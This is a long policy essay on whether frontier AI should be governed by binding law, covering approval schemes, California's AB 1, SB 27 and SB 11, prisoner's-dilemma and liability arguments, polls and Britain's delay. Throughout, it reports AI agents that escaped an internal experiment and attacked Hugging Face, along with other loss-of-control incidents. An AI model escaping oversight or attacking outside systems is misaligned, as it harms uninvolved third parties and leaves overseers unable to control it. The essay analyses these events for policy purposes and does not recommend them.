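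China has had something closer to prior approval since August 2023. Its interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and registration of the algorithm for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The measures deal heavily with content, including political content, and do not apply to AI that a company researches or develops without offering it to the public in China. Registration therefore offers little protection against an agent that escapes during an internal experiment. It shows that a government can require checks on a large number of AI services before release, at least when it is willing to restrict their output.

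The Trump administration came close to the idea in spring 2026. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then said the White House was studying an order to allow the release of such models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The June order made early access voluntary. A Senate bill provided for 45 days of access, but Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it in September.

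Hassett's phrase sets a standard that nobody can currently meet. Tests can show that a model gives dangerous help, but they cannot prove that no prompt will ever elicit it. An approving authority would have to accept a weaker standard, such as no known way past the safeguards after a fixed amount of expert effort. The authority would need people able to judge that effort, computing power to repeat the tests, and access to the version the company plans to release.

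A waiting period also delays harmless models. Suppose a new model would add $5 billion a year to its developer's revenue. A 45-day wait would cost the developer about $600 million in sales, ignoring what customers lose. If 100 such models had to wait and one was dangerous, the total cost would be about $60 billion, so the benefits would exceed the cost only if the system prevented a disaster costing more than that. An authority that could identify the ten most suspicious models and delay only those would reduce the cost to about $6 billion, but the delays would prevent no disaster if the dangerous model was among the other 90.

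A delay loses revenue, and it might also leave vulnerabilities open for longer, because a model like Mythos can help people repair software as well as attack it. However, the owners of important systems could use the model first during the 45 days. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about a quarter in that time. The delay to progress is therefore noticeable but not ruinous, provided that officials answer on time.

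Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were running experimental models inside OpenAI. Requiring approval before training would cover such models, but officials would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do, based on little more than its planned size and the developer's record.

### The Senate draft

If officials can stop a model but do not have to approve it first, the company may go ahead unless they intervene. Officials then have to find the dangerous models themselves, but they do not have to delay the others.

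*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of a bill that Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

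The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would leave out loss of control. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill.

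Court review would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but much depends on whether the model stays blocked during the case. If it stays blocked for six months, the company may win the right to release it only after rivals have built better models. If the company can release it in the meantime, a ruling against release may come too late, particularly for an open-weight model. A sensible bill would keep the block in place but require a decision within weeks. The court would also need access to secret test results and someone who could explain them.

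### The export directive on Anthropic's models

The American government has already used export controls, which were meant for another purpose, to stop some people from using a frontier model. According to CSIS, a directive issued on 12 June 2026 blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for people who were not US citizens.

Export controls can work quickly and carry real penalties, but they govern who may have a technology, not whether it is safe. An American criminal could misuse the same model that the directive kept from a Canadian hospital, and a model that evaded its developer's control would be just as dangerous if Americans were supervising it. A wrongful restriction also falls on people because of their citizenship, regardless of how they meant to use the model.

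The episode weakens the objection that a statutory power would bring the state into decisions now left to companies, because the state is already involved. A statute could at least specify the grounds for an order, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal.

### AB 1 and emergency orders

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a much more direct power on 7 December 2026. Her bill AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would amend SB 53 to let the state's emergency services office (OES) order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. This is broader than the shutdown duty in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to switch their models off. A CSIS study covering the period to June had concluded that shutdown duties had lost support, but six months later California's attorney general was co-sponsoring AB 1.

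The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises the other main changes:

- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers.
- Developers would assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition would include loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer.
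- A "large" developer would be one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue.

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. He strongly endorses the bill and expects legislators to fix its technical problems. The spending test would close the gap for well-funded start-ups with few customers, and state assignment would remove the conflict of interest that Illinois leaves in place.

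The evaluators may matter more than the emergency orders. OpenAI took nine days to find evidence that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A report within 24 hours of that discovery would have reached OES about ten days after the attack started, too late for an order to contain much of the attack. But one of OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in late May. An on-site evaluator might have heard about them and had no reason to withhold them.

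### When an emergency order is worth its cost

OES would rarely be certain that a model was dangerous. If p is the probability that it is, L the loss that an order would prevent and C the cost of stopping a harmless model, an order is worth issuing when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost $600 million if the model is harmless, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $60 billion. The order is then justified if p, the probability that the model would cause the disaster, is above about 1%. If the order has only an even chance of working, perhaps because someone has already copied the weights, the threshold rises to about 2%.

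The arithmetic favours caution, but a power used this way would be hard to keep. An agency that issued orders at exactly the 1% threshold would stop 99 harmless models for every dangerous one. The companies would publicise each mistake, and few people would hear about the disasters the agency prevented. Officials who expected this might wait for much stronger evidence and miss the cases the power was meant for.

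Short orders reduce the problem because C is smaller. A three-day pause of the same model costs about $40 million, so OES could reasonably order one on a suspicion, then require better evidence before extending it. Stopping a training run for three days is also easy to undo if the developer has saved its progress. But switching off a model that hospitals or banks rely on could itself injure people, so officials would need to know who was using it and whether an older model could replace it.

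### SB 27 and limits on AI research

AB 1 concerns particular models and incidents. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, addresses how fast companies develop new models. Its supporters worry that AI systems will soon do most of the research that produces more capable systems, leaving people too little time to check each generation. Thomas Woodside, whose group Secure AI Project co-sponsors both bills, told followers that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he said this was very uncertain.

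Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between research and development, serving customers and reducing risk, and an independent body would check these reports. OES could then limit the computing used for frontier research, require a minimum share for risk reduction, and delay the internal use of new models that automate AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that OES would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz thinks the bill could seriously slow progress in capabilities, and supports it for that reason. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively.

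A cap on the share of computing used for research controls speed only loosely. Suppose a company uses 600,000 of its million chips for research, and OES imposes a limit of 40%. The company must cut its research to 400,000 chips, but if it later doubles its total to two million, it may use 800,000, more than before the cap. A smaller laboratory with 100,000 chips and no customers would have to leave most of them idle or rent them out. Better algorithms would also let a company do more research with the same chips. An absolute limit avoids the first two problems, but it needs constant revision and could protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

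OES would also have to decide what counts as research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces risk, but often also makes the product more useful. A customer's question and an agent's research task may run on the same chips within the same second. Companies would have an incentive to label doubtful work as safety. Roon, a commentator Mowshowitz cites, supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about the choice of metric in its fractional compute caps. The monthly reports seem worth having even if the caps fail, because officials currently have no regular figures on how much of a developer's computing goes to making stronger models.

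A wrong limit under SB 27 would do more harm than a wrong order under AB 1. It would slow every project at five companies, including work on medicines and on safety itself, and the loss would be hard to see because it would be of things nobody had yet made. The argument for accepting that harm depends on how soon recursive self-improvement might arrive and how badly it might go, neither of which anyone can estimate well. The power to delay the internal use of a new research model is easier to defend, because it applies at the point where recursive self-improvement would begin and the company could keep using the previous model.

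### SB 11 and a moratorium

Mowshowitz describes a third bill, SB 11, as an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports a package that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which is presumably SB 11.

A moratorium spares officials from judging each model, but it needs a workable definition of the activity it bans. Programmers at AI companies already use models to write code, and a ban on all such help would stop ordinary software work. If the ban applied only when no human took part, a company could easily avoid it by having someone approve each step without reading it. The definition would have to be based on something an inspector can observe, such as how many experiments a system starts without a person's decision, and legislators would have to set the limit with very little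 evidence.

The end of a moratorium is as hard to design as the beginning. If it expires on a fixed date, developers may wait and then resume with more chips. If it lasts until someone shows that self-improving systems are safe, it has the same problem as Hassett's "proven safe" and could become permanent without anyone having voted for that. Legislators could instead end it once specific results are achieved, such as monitoring that catches a set proportion of deliberate escape attempts by test agents. This would give developers a reason to spend the pause on safety work.

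## The argument for binding law

Proposals as different as a yearly audit and a moratorium rest on much the same argument, which has four premises:

1. Frontier models could severely harm people who never agreed to take the risk.
2. Developers left alone will take less care than the public would want.
3. Promises do not close the gap.
4. A statute can close enough of the gap to be worth what it costs.

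The argument needs all four premises. Someone who accepts the first three but expects regulators to do the job badly has no reason to want a statute. The argument also proves less than some of its supporters would like, because a person could accept every premise and still think that only a modest law, such as compulsory incident reporting, is worth having.

### Origins in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out most of this argument four months before the Bletchley summit. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all necessarily endorsed every claim.

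Supporters of binding law give three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because people keep finding ways around them. And a model's abilities spread quickly once someone publishes, steals or imitates it. In February 2023, for example, Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. A court can't reverse a leak like that by awarding damages.

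Anderljung and colleagues judged that self-regulation was "unlikely to provide sufficient protection". They proposed safety standards, reporting duties and an authority able to punish violations, and reserved licensing for the riskiest activities. They also warned against hurrying, because early rules could burden safety research and a regulator without enough experts could end up serving the companies it supervises.

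In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he now thinks the risks are clear enough for "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could foresee that models might one day help make biological weapons, but not exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He says a detailed law could easily have created pointless work and missed the real risks, so the company supported disclosure rules instead. This is probably the most important recent statement of the argument, because binding law would restrict his own company's products and he had previously thought it premature.

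### Harm to people who never agreed

People who ask a chatbot for tax advice accept some risk that the advice is bad, but a model might also disrupt a hospital or water supply relied on by people who never accepted any risk. Hugging Face, similarly, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test in July.

Critics reply that the severe harms are speculative, since any estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is largely guesswork. They are right about the guesswork, but a precaution can be worthwhile without a precise estimate. If a $4 billion precaution would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion, it pays for itself when the chance of disaster is above 0.4%. A critic has to argue that the chance is lower than that, which is also a guess. But the same reasoning would justify precautions against any imagined disaster that is big enough, so supporters of binding law also need evidence that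 a model could actually cause the harm.

That evidence has improved. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that risks which used to be hypothetical are now "serious, documented concerns", citing models that exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without authorisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, an AI executive, worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in July, but more capable, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a fear rather than a measured risk. The incidents so far also provide very little evidence about biological weapons.

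### Why a firm might decline a worthwhile precaution

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $4 billion precaution would remove that chance. The precaution would save society an expected $10 billion, so it is well worth taking.

The developer is worth $300 billion and can't lose more than that, however much harm it does, because a court cannot normally make shareholders pay the rest. It therefore expects the precaution to save it only 1% of $300 billion, or $3 billion, which is less than the $4 billion the precaution costs. It skips the precaution and is $1 billion better off on average, while other people bear an expected loss of $7 billion.

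In general, if p is the probability of the harm, L its size, W what the firm is worth and c the cost of the precaution, society wants the precaution when

c < p × L

but the firm gains from it only when

c < p × (the smaller of L and W)

The two conditions are the same as long as the harm costs less than the firm is worth. If the worst outcome were $100 billion of damage, the threat of lawsuits could in principle make this firm careful enough. The example is also weaker for Google, whose parent company is worth trillions of dollars. But the example assumes that victims can prove which model harmed them. If they had only an even chance of proving it, and the firm worried only about lawsuits, it would expect to save just $1.5 billion.

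Executives may take the precaution anyway, because they care about the victims or because others pressure them. Opponents of new law say that reputation and insurers already supply that pressure. Amodei gives an example of reputational pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic.

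A bigger limitation is that recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, and before July they had little way of knowing how well OpenAI isolated its experiments. A ruined reputation also can't cost the firm in the example more than its $300 billion. Reputation would change that firm's decision only if, before any disaster, people punished it for skipping the precaution and this cost it more than $1 billion.

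Insurance could work better in theory. An insurer covering the whole trillion would charge at least $10 billion without the precaution and far less with it, so the firm would take the precaution to save on premiums. But a firm that can lose only $300 billion has no financial reason to insure the other $700 billion. A trillion dollars is also several times what insurers worldwide pay out for natural disasters in a typical year. Making cover compulsory, as legislators have for nuclear power stations, would require a binding law.

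Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep companies liable for the harm they cause, and both think liability is not enough by itself.

### Two firms that would both accept a rule

Competition can stop a firm from taking even a precaution that would pay for itself. Suppose a precaution costs each of two firms $2 billion, and each expects it to save itself $3 billion. A firm with no rival would take the precaution. But doing so delays the next model, and a firm that delays alone loses $5 billion of business to the other. The table shows each firm's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with neither taking the precaution.

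| | B takes the precaution | B declines |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the precaution** | A +1, B +1 | A −4, B +5 |
| **A declines** | A +5, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by declining the precaution whatever B does. If B takes it, A gets $5 billion by declining instead of $1 billion. If B declines, A gets nothing by declining instead of losing $4 billion. B reasons the same way, so both decline and get nothing, although each would prefer the $1 billion it would get if both took the precaution. Each would therefore accept a rule that required both to take it. This is why an executive can sincerely ask for a law while refusing to do alone what the law would require.

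Frontier developers face a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios also uses in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The article covers "Pacing the Frontier", a July statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers. Fortune (2026) reports that they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask it to order one now.

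Signing a statement takes little effort, and people competing to build frontier AI have an obvious motive to blame competition. But Anthropic acted on the same reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause.

The table shows a single round of competition, but real developers compete repeatedly, so each could take precautions for as long as the other did. This requires each to know what is happening inside the other's laboratory, and it fails if one company thinks a single reckless release would put it permanently ahead.

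### The antitrust suit of September 2026

The two firms could also agree to act together. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers, once notified, pause related work too. Developers resume when they have adequate safeguards. The fully voluntary version relies on public pressure. However, competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking antitrust law.

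On 12 September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

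On 18 September four paying subscribers sued those four companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they want triple damages and an injunction. Their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* contains no leaked documents and relies on executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

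According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Under that rule, each firm in the two-firm example could slow down only by itself, which it has good reason not to do. The plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

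The suit is evidence of legal risk, but it doesn't prove that the companies broke the law. A court might well decide that replying favourably to an essay doesn't amount to an agreement. Stan reports that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so the risk has not prevented all cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Still, with triple damages at stake, company lawyers will be wary of any agreement to delay a product. A statute largely avoids the problem, because each company can obey it without making an agreement with its rivals.

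### Whether better promises would be enough

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let in outside evaluators, and the signatories of the White House accord had agreed to hire auditors, so defenders of the voluntary system can say that the promises are getting better. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, who he says have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

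Karpf is right about penalties, but he underrates the evaluators. If they could tell each firm whether its rival had taken a precaution, cooperation would be much easier. But evaluators could not change what a firm gains by declining to take it. Promises also bind only the companies that make them. Studies of the earlier pledges found the leading developers well ahead of the rest, so the public may be in most danger from a company that promised very little. If every frontier developer gave outsiders permanent access and let them publish what they found, the case against relying on promises would be much weaker.

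### How strong a statute would have to be

In the single-firm example, the developer gains $1 billion by skipping the precaution, so a law would change its decision only if the expected fine were larger. With two competing firms, the expected fine would have to exceed $4 billion, whatever the other firm did.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter a firm in either case. The European maximum is about $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. That would deter the single firm if its chance of paying the full amount were above two in three, but it could never be enough in the two-firm game. An order keeping the model off the market might work in both. The examples support a law with serious powers much better than they support the American laws now in force, which are mainly valuable for the information they produce.

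A law can be worthwhile even if it doesn't always work. Society gains a net $6 billion whenever a firm takes the $4 billion precaution, so a law that cost $500 million to administer and obey would be worth having if it raised the chance of a firm doing so by more than about 8 percentage points. This assumes that officials require the right precaution and don't delay useful work, and opponents of legislation mainly dispute these assumptions.

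### Who should decide

There is also a democratic argument for legislation, which applies even if companies are careful. If a risk falls on everyone, the public should have a say in how large it may be. Even an executive with excellent judgement has no authority to decide that strangers should live with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The public usually gets its say by electing legislators, which is how democracies set safety rules for aircraft and medicines.

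Amodei agrees that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace, because his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The argument is about who decides whether to accept the risk, and elected bodies may decide to accept it. American voters elected a president who wants AI development to continue largely unrestricted. Legislators in Sacramento do not represent people in Nairobi or Mumbai, who would bear some of the same risk.

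Recent polls suggest that most Americans want the government to do more about AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The table paraphrases the questions and quotes the AP-NORC answer options.

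| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 "extremely" or "very" important |
| Quinnipiac | Importance of the US establishing guardrails for AI | 91% very or somewhat important |
| Quinnipiac | Whether safety should come before innovation | 81% yes |
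| Quinnipiac | Slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better | Nearly 8 in 10 in favour |
| Quinnipiac | Importance of staying ahead of China | 69% agreed |

The wording of some of these questions makes agreement easy. Hardly anyone opposes keeping AI under human control, and "guardrails" could mean a licensing system or a published safety policy. Quinnipiac also asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development, and a vast majority said yes. This question is better because it at least includes a tradeoff. But most people also wanted to stay ahead of China, and the results do not show which aim they would put first.

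Support for AI rules crosses party lines, though not evenly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on a July survey that came closer to asking about legislation, and found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. Support for regulation also predates the recent incidents. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later one in which 70% did.

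### Developers that ask for legislation

Several companies that a safety statute would bind now say they want one. Anthropic's June proposal is the most detailed. Outside testers would assess each covered model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for fines that are based on worldwide revenue and increase with repeated violations.

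In November, Amodei added embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to his list of what federal law should contain. He also said states should be free to go further in most areas.

OpenAI published its plan eight days before Anthropic's. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as a large difference between the two plans. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has also asked for legislation, and the company recommends government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, according to Newsweek.

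These companies have several things to gain. A law would make their rivals pay for precautions too, as in the two-firm example. It might also protect their lead. CSIS found that the state bills that became law mostly resemble what large developers already do. Complying therefore costs those developers less than it would cost a newcomer. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that regulation can strengthen established companies. A single federal standard would save these companies money if it replaced the state laws, and asking for regulation is good publicity for a company that wants the public to trust it.

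This is a reason to look closely at the rules the companies propose, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt small start-ups, which counts against the suspicion that it wants to keep them out of the market. Its plan would also let officials block Anthropic's own next model. OpenAI's June plan would have restricted OpenAI less, because the company could still have released a model after a bad evaluation.

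## The objection that legislation is premature or unnecessary

Someone can accept that frontier models are dangerous and still oppose a new statute. One objection is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules, so legislators should wait. Another is that existing law, such as negligence law, already deals with the harm. People often make both objections together, but they need separate answers.

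### Acting early or waiting

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report* to help governments with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on poor evidence and waiting while people remain exposed. Their findings show how quickly the evidence goes out of date. They reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. A rule based on the earlier figure would have been wrong by a factor of three before most legislatures could have passed it.

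The British scholar David Collingridge described a more general version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong, and did not conclude that governments should wait.

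The case for waiting is strongest when bad rules are hard to repeal and a short delay would bring real information. Suppose legislators think a draft rule is as likely to be good as bad, and that they will learn which it is if they wait a year. A good rule would be worth $2 billion a year after costs, and a bad one would waste $2 billion a year. If a bad rule could be repealed after a year, passing the rule now would bring an expected gain of $1 billion and an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would make no difference whether they waited. If repeal would take ten years, the expected loss would be $10 billion and they should wait. But if they would learn nothing from a year's delay, they would only face the same choice again.

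### Researchers who want more evidence first

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case against early restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and that people would therefore have time to notice and fix problems. They oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence and would rather make society more resilient, for example through better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, which help wherever the threat comes from. Kapoor and others have also argued that researchers should measure a model's marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with a search engine and a textbook.

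Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more dismissive. In 2024 he compared urgent talk of controlling superhuman AI to worrying in 1925 about airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. But Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 to regulate the aeroplanes that existed, with pilot licences and aircraft inspections, and later laws dealt with jets.

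Some politicians shared these doubts. A House of Lords committee called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and considered cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation more important, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reports that the committee also saw a "real and growing" risk that the largest companies would capture their regulators.

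The Hugging Face attack weakens part of this case, because the Lords had already listed cyberattacks among the near-term risks, and foreseeing one didn't require believing in superintelligence. But the attack also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well, because the victim detected the intrusion, the damage was modest and the developer then improved its monitoring.

The best reply is that a high bar for evidence favours frontier developers, because they run most of the tests and own the logs. OpenAI, for example, had not made public most of the losses of control that it reported to California's investigators. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, compares calls for more proof about AI with those of the tobacco industry, which spent decades asking for more research while keeping damaging findings to itself. The paper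 concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence.

Their argument justifies making companies report what they know, but it doesn't by itself justify stopping them, because a company's secrecy doesn't prove that its models are dangerous. The two sides disagree less about reporting than they seem to, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want more transparency and better data on failures. Kapoor and Casper both helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, so the disagreement doesn't come from having read different research.

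### Britain as a test case

In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government chose to wait, saying before the Bletchley summit that it would not rush to regulate. In May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own sector, but they wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if that proved insufficient. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that they also asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused the AI Safety Institute early access to their models.

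Labour, which formed the next government, promised more than its predecessor. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), quotes the party's 2024 manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July contained a similar commitment. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would follow within a year and turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, but the bill never appeared. Press reports in 2025 said that ministers first wanted to align with the new Trump administration and later preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

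Rough writes that by October 2026 the government had still not introduced legislation on the most powerful models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used that power. A government spokesperson conceded in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

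Ministers then tried a smaller step. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords could deal with AI, for instance through the reporting of near misses. The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. In a hostile opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes much broader powers, under which ministers could inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. The powers would apply to a developer that counted as a critical supplier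 to, say, an energy company, so they would presumably not cover an experimental model with no British customers.

The amendment did not satisfy MPs. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of guaranteed access to models, mandatory incident reporting and any power to stop a release. The committee recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new frontier AI law and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). He feared that Britain might lose access to the best models. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett,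 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

Waiting had some benefits. Britain avoided writing a compute threshold into law just before such thresholds started to become outdated. A law written in 2024 would probably have focused on tests before release and might not have covered agents that escape during an experiment. The renamed AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, kept its good relations with developers and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October.

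But that access still depends on goodwill. Narayan said that officials had spent several weeks working with the companies and the American government to keep it. A company can stop cooperating, and no British law requires it to tell the institute about an incident or to change its plans when the institute finds a problem. The delay may also have made legislation harder. Reynolds' main argument in 2026 was that Britain could not risk losing American models, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Nobody can know whether a law passed in 2024 would have met less resistance, but Britain could have built on recent promises of cooperation.

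The evidence for Reynolds' fear is mixed. Smith cites research by GovAI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding frontier law and Britain has none, so Britain's 7% must have other causes, perhaps including its data protection and online safety laws. The gap of four percentage points suggests that binding rules need not stop companies from releasing models in a country. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by leaving it. Companies also give the institute access before release voluntarily, and they could withdraw it without giving up any customers.

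### Laws designed to change

Legislators can answer part of the objection by writing laws that are easier to correct. One method is to attach a duty to a measured capability, for example by requiring extra security only once a model can complete a specified hacking test unaided. Legislators then don't have to predict when a model will pass the test, and sceptics who expect that to take decades lose little by agreeing to the law.

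The difficulty is measurement. Constantin reports that two OpenAI tools broke the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test in five hours. A legal duty triggered by that test would now apply to both tools, but the test could no longer distinguish them from much stronger ones. Somebody has to keep writing harder tests, and the law has to allow this. Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests suggest that some triggers would be unclear when it mattered most. A trigger also doesn't settle how safe is safe enough, and no frontier law has a numerical measure of that.

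An expiry date deals more directly with entrenched mistakes. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 gave ministers sweeping powers, but most were due to lapse after two years, and MPs voted on them every six months. A frontier AI law could last three years and then lapse unless legislators renewed it. In the earlier calculation, this would cut the expected loss from an entrenched bad rule from $10 billion to $3 billion. But a good law can lapse too. The American ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, and a deadlocked legislature might let an AI law lapse in the same way. Companies could also put off expensive compliance in the hope that the law would expire.

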